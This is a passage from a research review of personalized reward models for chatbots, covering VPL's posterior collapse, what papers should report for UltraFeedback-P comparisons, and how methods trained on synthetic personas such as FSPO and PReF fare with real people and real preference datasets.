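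The studies used different values of β, but the effect of this difference has not been established. The 2024 text experiments used a β of zero, which removes the penalty for moving away from the prior. The encoder can then make its distribution very narrow, so that z contains almost no random noise and is easier for the reward model to use. Kim and Kim did not test a β of zero.

However, the penalty in their experiments was too small to make ignoring the user worthwhile. Separating two users takes only one dimension, which adds a penalty of 2.3 in the earlier example, or about 0.000007 after multiplying by a β of 0.000003. If the users disagree on every pair, using z to go from 50% to 75% accuracy could reduce the prediction loss from 0.69 to 0.56.

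On UF-P-2, VPL also collapsed completely at the smallest β tested, which is hard to explain if the penalty was the main cause. Training may instead have failed to make the vector useful early on. Running VPL with β at zero on Kim and Kim's data would show whether the penalty mattered.

The base model affected VPL's accuracy on *Pets*. In Kim and Kim's experiments, VPL's accuracy fell from 99.67% with Llama 3.2 3B to 75.33% with Llama 3.1 8B, while SPL scored 100% with both. They don't say which version of *Pets* they used, but their single-reward scores of 57% and 61% suggest the version that only compares dogs with cats. VPL still beat the 8B single-reward model by almost 15 points, so the collapse may have been incomplete in these runs.

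Base model size can't fully explain the different results on UF-P-2. VPL worked well with Llama 2 7B in 2024, but in 2026 it gained almost nothing with either a smaller model (3B) or a slightly larger one (8B). The mix of agreed and conflicting pairs could explain both the higher single-reward score and VPL's small gains, since agreed pairs let the reward model improve without using z. Testing this explanation would require changing only the mix.

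### Comparing methods within one study

Choi and colleagues ran VPL, PAL and CoPL on the same data. The table shows each method's accuracy in percent for seen users, in the versions with two groups and exactly eight labels per user and those with four groups and exactly 16.

| Groups and base model | Single-reward | VPL | PAL | CoPL | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, Gemma 2B | 61.8 | 61.1 | 60.0 | 63.8 | 64.5 |
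| Two, Gemma 7B | 62.0 | 62.4 | 62.6 | 63.9 | 66.8 |
| Four, Gemma 2B | 56.2 | 56.0 | 57.0 | 62.6 | 61.5 |
| Four, Gemma 7B | 56.8 | 58.9 | 57.2 | 62.9 | 62.2 |

With Gemma 2B, VPL did no better than the single-reward model. It was right on 50.3% of the conflicting pairs in the two-group dataset. This was separate evidence, a year before Kim and Kim's paper, that VPL's 2024 results might not carry over to other versions of the data. However, VPL led by two points with four groups and Gemma 7B.

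CoPL's lead on the four-group dataset comes from the graph that links users to responses. When Choi and colleagues replaced the user vectors from the graph with ordinary learned ones, accuracy with Gemma 2B fell from 62.6% to 56.8%, about the same as the single-reward model's. CoPL could beat the oracle with four groups because it learns from everyone's labels, while each of the oracle's models learns from only one group's.

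CoPL and SPL have similar scores, but this does not show that they are equally good, because they used different base models and different amounts of information about each user. Each method's lead over a baseline trained on the same data is more informative, though that lead also depends on how many pairs conflict and how many labels each user provides.

Even within one paper, accuracy can refer to different tests. CoPL's graph network predicted 84.8% of held-out labels in the two-group dataset and 90.0% in the four-group dataset, far more than the final reward model. The graph network predicted choices between responses it already had information about from other users, while the reward model had to score new pairs from their text. CoPL can therefore infer users' preferences fairly well, and most of its remaining errors probably come from scoring the responses.

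Other researchers have also found VPL's user vector hard to train. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) identifies posterior collapse as a basic obstacle to using VPL in federated learning, where each device has little data and users differ widely. Kim and Kim cite work by Nam and colleagues (2025), two of whom also worked on VPL, as evidence that it is hard to compress a user's text preferences into one vector. Nam and colleagues' method, PLUS, uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write a summary of each user. Researchers can read the summary to check whether it describes the user, which they can't do with a vector.

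### What a paper should publish

The name UltraFeedback-P is not enough to identify the test. For other researchers to compare a score with their own, a paper should include:

- The exact training and test files, with the number of pairs left after each filter and the share on which users conflict. Changed versions need new names, as Choi and colleagues gave theirs.
- Separate accuracies for agreed and conflicting pairs, with scores for a single-reward model and an oracle on the same data. The bound for a model that ignores the user should appear alongside them.
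- The number of context pairs per user, the pool they come from, and whether any test responses also appear in the training data.
- The base model and training settings. For VPL, these include β and how it changes during training, with a run at zero.
- A test with reversed or random context answers. If accuracy on conflicting pairs stays the same, the model is not using the user's answers.

Repeating the training with different random seeds cannot replace these details. Kim and Kim's single-reward score on UF-P-2 varied by only 0.03 points across three seeds with the smaller Llama model, but was 12 points above the GPT-2 score from 2024.

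## Do results on synthetic users hold for real people?

Two research teams have personalized chatbots with the help of synthetic users and then tested them on people. People preferred the personalized responses about two thirds of the time, compared with more than four fifths of the time for synthetic users.

### Training on 1,500 personas, testing on 50 people

*FSPO* (few-shot preference optimization; Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) treats each user as a separate small learning task. During training, a language model reads a few of one user's labelled pairs and learns to favour the response that user chose in another pair. After training on many users, it should be able to adapt to a new user from a few labels. The training objective, IPO, is closely related to DPO. In an extended version, the model first writes a description of the user and then uses it to answer.

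The researchers built three tasks, with about 1.4 million preference examples in total.

| Task | What the model writes | How the users differ |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | Reviews of films, television, anime and books | Positive or negative, concise or verbose |
| Explain Like I'm X (ELIX) | Explanations, for example of how beaches form | Five education levels, or 550 users with expertise in different subjects |
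| Roleplay | Answers to everyday questions | 1,500 personas built from age, gender and location |

Singh and colleagues wanted diverse responses, because users can't disagree about near-copies. When they sampled several answers to a Roleplay question from one small model, the answers had an average similarity of 0.94, where 1 means identical in meaning. They then had the model list several viewpoints and write an answer from each. For a question about learning to cook, one viewpoint might lead to online videos and another to a cooking class. Writing from different viewpoints lowered the similarity to 0.78, and using several models lowered it to 0.71.

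They also wanted each persona to be consistent, but a short persona leaves most choices open. When GPT-4o labelled the same pair repeatedly for the same persona, the labels had an average entropy of 0.64 nats, which is about the entropy of a 66:34 split and close to the 0.69 of a coin toss. So whenever a persona didn't settle a choice, the researchers had GPT-4o pick a response at random and add a detail to the persona that would justify the pick. The average entropy fell to 0.13 nats, about that of a 97:3 split.

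Singh and colleagues point out that the random picks may also make the personas less stereotyped. But random picks can give a persona tastes that rarely occur together in real people. To remove other inconsistencies, they showed GPT-4o each pair in both orders and discarded pairs where the order changed its choice. They also regenerated data when users disagreed so much that learning about one would not help with another.

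The table shows how often each method's Roleplay responses beat those of the original chatbot, Llama 3.2 3B. A language model with access to the persona judged the responses.

| Method | Win rate on synthetic users |
|---|---|
| Labelled examples in the prompt, no training | 63.2% |
| VPL | 67.3% |
| IPO without information about the user | 72.4% |
| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO with a written description of the user | 90.3% |
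| Original chatbot with the true persona in its prompt | 90.9% |

The IPO result shows that much of the improvement over the original chatbot didn't require personalization. If the win rates follow the Bradley–Terry formula, FSPO would beat IPO in about 64% of direct comparisons. With four labelled pairs per user, FSPO beat the original chatbot 72.1% of the time, no better than IPO. It needed eight pairs to reach 82.6%.

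For the human study, Singh and colleagues recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and balanced them by gender and continent. Each person first chose between two responses to each of nine questions, and FSPO received these choices as information about that person. The person then compared an FSPO response with a baseline response for each of 11 new questions.

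FSPO won 68.2% of comparisons with the original chatbot and 72.3% with one fine-tuned on responses from the synthetic dataset. The researchers matched the responses in length, formatting and number of viewpoints, so these features probably don't explain the result. Chance is also unlikely to explain it. They tested significance as if each person's 11 answers were independent, but FSPO's lead is large enough that this probably doesn't matter.

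However, the participants never compared FSPO with unpersonalized IPO. People might also have preferred IPO's responses to the original chatbot's, so nobody knows how much of the 68.2% came from personalization. The fine-tuned chatbot is a poor substitute for IPO because it learned to imitate responses without learning which ones users rejected. Showing participants some responses personalized for someone else, as Salehi and colleagues did with images, would measure the benefit of personalization more directly.

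### Learning tastes from 84 invented users

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) used much simpler synthetic users. Its method, PReF, has the same structure as Barreto and colleagues' RFM, with shared features and personal weights. To reduce the number of labels needed from a new user, PReF selects the response pair whose label is most uncertain under its current estimate of that user's weights. In simulations, 15 labels collected this way were as useful as more than 40 labels on random pairs.

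PReF's main dataset, Attributes, has seven pairs of opposite traits, including verbose and concise, formal and informal, and polite and rude. Each synthetic user likes two traits from different pairs, which gives 84 users. GPT-4o played all of them and judged the same 100 response pairs for each. Some of the features that PReF learned closely matched the traits, such as one that ran from informal to formal.

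Shenfeld and colleagues wanted to use PRISM's real labels for a second dataset but couldn't, because PReF learns from different people's judgements of the same response pair, and PRISM's participants each rated responses in their own conversations. They therefore kept the participants' profiles and replaced the labels. A small language model rewrote responses to suit particular participants, and GPT-4o then judged each pair in the role of 50 different participants, producing about 110,000 labels.

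Scores on this version of PRISM measure how well PReF predicts GPT-4o's guesses about which responses the participants would prefer, and those guesses may differ from the participants' own choices. With five labels per user, PReF's responses beat unpersonalized ones 76.7% of the time. Responses based on instructions that the participants had written for their own chatbots did so 61.9% of the time. This doesn't show that five labels reveal more than a person's own instructions, because a language model decided which response each participant would like.

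The human study used features learned from the 84 invented users. Shenfeld and colleagues recruited 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers in science and engineering at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer compared 30 pairs of responses. PReF used the first 15 choices to estimate that volunteer's weights. Each of the remaining 15 pairs contained GPT-4o's usual answer and a personalized revision of it.

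The volunteers preferred the personalized response 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57.4% to 76.6%. This interval is about twice as wide as it would be if the 420 choices were independent, which suggests that the volunteers differed a lot. Some chose the personalized response almost every time, while others were nearly indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that the traits in the dataset didn't cover what the indifferent volunteers cared about.

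This study also lacks a comparison that would isolate the effect of personalization. GPT-4o wrote many revisions of its usual answer with different combinations of traits, and PReF picked the revision with the highest predicted score for each volunteer. Some of the revisions may have been better for everyone.

The table compares the synthetic and human results. The win rates are against unpersonalized responses.

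| Method | Synthetic users | Real people | Number of people | Labels from each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSPO | 82.6% | 68.2% | 50 | 9 |
| PReF | 83% with 10 labels, 85% with 20 | 67% | 28 | 15 |

Both methods lost about 15 points or more with real people. Inconsistent choices could explain a drop this large. If people picked the response they liked less in about 22% of comparisons, that alone would lower FSPO's 82.6% to 68.2%. The methods may also have misjudged people whose tastes were unlike any synthetic user's. People didn't answer the same question twice in either study, so we can't separate these explanations.

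### Personalized reward models on real labels

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) tested several personalized methods on choices people made about their own chatbot conversations. Its benchmark, PersonalRewardBench, combines data from PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask a question and choose between answers from two anonymous models. The benchmark includes 723 PRISM users with a median of 22 pairs each, and 131 Chatbot Arena users with a median of seven.

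The researchers kept only users with at least five pairs, and only questions that GPT-4o-mini considered suitable for personalization. They then selected pairs on which five language-model judges disagreed. But disagreement between models is an imperfect guide to disagreement between people. Some of these pairs may contain two nearly equal responses, which would make the person's choice hard for any method to predict.

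In SynthesizeMe, Ryan and colleagues' own method, a language model guesses the reasons for a person's choices and keeps the guesses that help predict that person's other choices. The model then writes a persona from these reasons. They added the persona to a reward model's input during both training and testing. The table shows accuracy in percent for two sizes of Llama model.

| Method | Chatbot Arena, 3B | Chatbot Arena, 8B | PRISM, 3B | PRISM, 8B |
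|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPO | 53.9 | 56.7 | 55.3 | 56.5 |
| VPL | 56.7 | 54.9 | 58.3 | 58.2 |
| PAL | 60.6 | 56.7 | 56.8 | 54.2 |
| Single-reward model | 69.0 | 68.3 | 61.7 | 64.3 |
| Reward model with SynthesizeMe personas | 69.0 | 67.3 | 61.5 | 63.1 |

The single-reward model beat GPO, VPL and PAL in every column, but it had far more training data. It doesn't need context pairs, so the researchers trained it on the unfiltered datasets, with about 23,000 training examples from Chatbot Arena and 44,000 from PRISM. The filtered Chatbot Arena training set has only 23 users. The results therefore show that many labels from other people can be more useful than a few from the person in question, but not that the personalized methods would lose with the same training data.

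The last two rows are a fairer comparison because both reward models learned from the larger datasets. Adding personas made no difference in one column and lowered accuracy slightly in the other three. With a 70B model, personas raised accuracy by 0.7 points on Chatbot Arena and 0.5 points on PRISM. All these differences are within the margin of error.

Personalization helped more when a language model judged the responses without training on the dataset. Showing the 70B model examples of the person's earlier choices raised its accuracy from 56.7% to 62.0% on Chatbot Arena and from 54.4% to 57.8% on PRISM. Even a few real labels therefore contain some usable information about the person, although these scores are still below the single-reward model's.

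Ryan and colleagues also checked whether the personas described the right people. PRISM's participants had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a chatbot. GPT-4o-mini judged that 56.1% of the 70B model's personas were a strong match for these statements. When they paired each persona with a random participant instead, about 46% were still strong matches. Most of the matches could therefore come from descriptions general enough to fit many people.

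One result on PRISM is far higher than the others. In an appendix, Singh and colleagues report that FSPO predicted 82.8% of choices on held-out pairs, compared with 61.7% for unpersonalized IPO. They appear to have trained FSPO on PRISM's own labels, so this is evidence for the method but doesn't show that the synthetic users helped.

Singh and colleagues don't describe how they divided the pairs between the context and the test set. PRISM's participants rated several responses to the same prompt, so one set of ratings can produce several related pairs. If FSPO's context shows that someone preferred A to B and B to C, predicting that they preferred A to C takes no knowledge of their tastes. A test that put each conversation entirely in either the context or the test set would rule out this shortcut.

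### Where personalization has little to add

Having few labels per person can't explain every small gain. Reddit TL;DR has thousands of labels from its most active annotators, and Dong and colleagues used the five most active to compare eight methods, including a vanilla single-reward model. They repeated the comparison on two synthetic datasets, an eight-user version of *PersonalLLM* and the data from *Personalized Soups*. The table shows how much the users in each dataset disagreed. A pair counts as strongly disputed if at least 30% of users differ from the majority.

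| Dataset | Pairs with any disagreement | Strongly disputed pairs | How often a majority vote matches each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Personalized Soups* | 100% | 98% | 51% to 59% |
| *PersonalLLM* | 87% | 16% | 33% to 93% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 49% | 27% | 81% to 87% |

On Reddit TL;DR, all the methods performed about equally well except one, which put a user's past choices in the prompt of a small language model and did little better than guessing. The methods differed much more on the synthetic datasets, by up to 36% where users disagreed most. The best method overall learned a vector for each user and a reward model shared by all users. Training a separate reward model for each user came second.

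Dong and colleagues describe the room for personalization as the gap between a single-reward model's accuracy and a person's consistency. Even if Reddit TL;DR's annotators agreed with their own earlier choices 90% of the time, which is probably optimistic, personalization could add only three to nine points to the accuracy of a perfect model of the majority. A 25-point lead on UF-P-2 is therefore unlikely to reappear on summaries.

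### Real disagreement that existing datasets miss

Small gains on real labels don't prove that people have similar tastes, because people can only express a preference between the responses they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives the example of users who tell a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some might want a reply that draws on their faith, and others might want secular advice. If every candidate response is secular, their labels won't reveal this difference.

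To find out how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each of 20 everyday prompts, participants chose among four responses: two that represented opposite values, a balanced one, and an ordinary response from Llama 3.3 70B. Most prompts concerned one of two contrasts from the World Values Survey, either secular versus traditional values or self-expression versus survival (physical and economic security).

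People in every country varied widely, but 21 language models answering the same prompts in English nearly always leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Only 41% of people scored at least as high as the lowest model scores on both scales. When a model wrote four separate responses to a prompt, the set included a traditional response 15% of the time on average.

Asking one model to write four responses together that represent diverse values raised this figure to 60%. Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the added variety made preferences easier to learn. They used prompts from PRISM and a synthetic user, a GPT-4o judge that always preferred the response closer to one chosen value. Chatbots fine-tuned on the judge's choices among PRISM's original responses expressed the chosen value hardly more often than before. Those fine-tuned on its choices among the more varied responses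 beat the original chatbots in about 70% to 90% of comparisons.

The experiment shows that a learner can miss a preference when it learns from PRISM's responses, even if the user is perfectly clear about it. Writing contrasting responses, as Castricato and colleagues did for *PERSONA*, may therefore correct a fault in ordinary preference data as well as adding artificial conflict. The experiment doesn't show that people would have liked the new chatbots, because the same judge labelled the training data and scored the results.

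The survey gives less support to datasets that divide users into opposed camps. People's average scores formed a single peak near the balanced response, with many people on either side. Random variation in each person's choices probably accounts for some of the spread, because each average covers only a few prompts. Still, scores from two opposed camps would normally form two peaks. For these values, a continuous range of weights looks more realistic than two groups who disagree on every pair.

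Zhang and colleagues used the varied responses to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. The median participant made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM. At least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can measure disagreement directly. Participants explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons, which could help distinguish real differences in taste from careless answers. These features make Community Alignment better suited than PRISM to testing personalized reward models on real people.

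### Do language models reproduce human variety?

Even with suitable responses, a language model playing a user may not choose as that person would. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (Hung, Midha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with conjoint experiments, a common method in political science. Participants choose between profiles, such as those of two political candidates, whose attributes vary at random. From many choices, researchers can estimate how much each attribute affects the chance that people choose a profile.

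Hung and colleagues repeated six published studies on subjects such as immigration, housing and climate agreements, with 13 experimental setups in total. For each original participant, they gave a language model that person's demographic description and the same profiles to choose between. They used five models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, two Llama models and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The models often estimated the overall popularity of individual attributes closely, and they sometimes recovered whether an attribute made a profile more or less attractive. They did poorly at predicting which profile a particular person chose, how large each effect was, and how groups of people differed. Results also varied by model.

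A matching average can hide errors of this kind. Suppose that, in two equally large groups, 60% of older participants and 40% of younger ones choose the more experienced candidate. A language model that chooses this candidate half the time for every participant has the right average but misses the effect of age. *PersonalLLM*'s comparison with American survey answers has the same weakness. For personalized reward learning, the differences between people matter more than the average.

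These experiments are indirect evidence about chatbot preferences, since their participants compared lists of political attributes, not chatbot responses. Language models may be better at predicting who would like a formal answer than who would support a housing project. Newer models might also do better, since Hung and colleagues avoided the most advanced ones to limit cost and to get quick choices without long reasoning. However, the training data may have included the published studies, which should have helped the models match the human results. Hung and colleagues therefore treat their overall results as an upper bound on how well these models perform.

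### Why unrealistic users can still be useful

Synthetic users can expose a method's faults even if they don't resemble real people. Dong and colleagues found that two methods, GPO and a reward model that takes a user's ID as input, failed to learn the opposing preferences in *Personalized Soups*, even with more training data. The same methods performed about as well as the others on Reddit TL;DR, where there was less disagreement to learn. Real people rarely disagree on every pair, but a method that can't learn such clear differences is unlikely to learn subtle ones from the same amount of data. This reasoning doesn't apply to a method like DPL on UF-P-2, where the pooled labels make the two groups impossible to separate.

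Success is harder to generalize, even from one synthetic dataset to another. GPO failed on *Personalized Soups* but was the best method for new users on *PersonalLLM*, where it needed only 30 to 300 labels per person to approach the accuracy of reward models trained on each user's full data. On Ryan and colleagues' labels from real people, it was one of the weakest methods.

Dong and colleagues also cite an argument by Balog and Zhai that a simulation can help researchers develop better algorithms without perfectly copying human preferences. This argument is easiest to defend when synthetic users supply the training data and people do the final evaluation. Singh and colleagues compare their approach to domain randomization in robotics, which trains a robot in many varied simulations so that the real world falls within the range it has already met. Their personas need to cover the ways people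 differ, but no single persona has to be realistic.

PReF's 84 invented users are a clearer case, because each has exactly two traits, and nobody's taste in chatbot responses works that way. PReF learned from these users to recognise features such as formality and length, then used each volunteer's own choices to determine how much those features should count. If the features are useful, errors in the synthetic population matter less, since a new person doesn't have to resemble any of the 84.

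Training on synthetic preferences can also make a reward model worse at judging safety and reasoning. Dong and colleagues started with a model that already performed well on tests of both, and trained copies of it on individual users. Copies trained on users from *PersonalLLM* and *Personalized Soups* predicted preferences better but lost up to 20% on those tests. For copies trained on Reddit TL;DR's annotators, both kinds of score stayed about the same. The losses may come from strong disagreement rather than from the users being synthetic, so training on real people with unusual preferences could cause them too.
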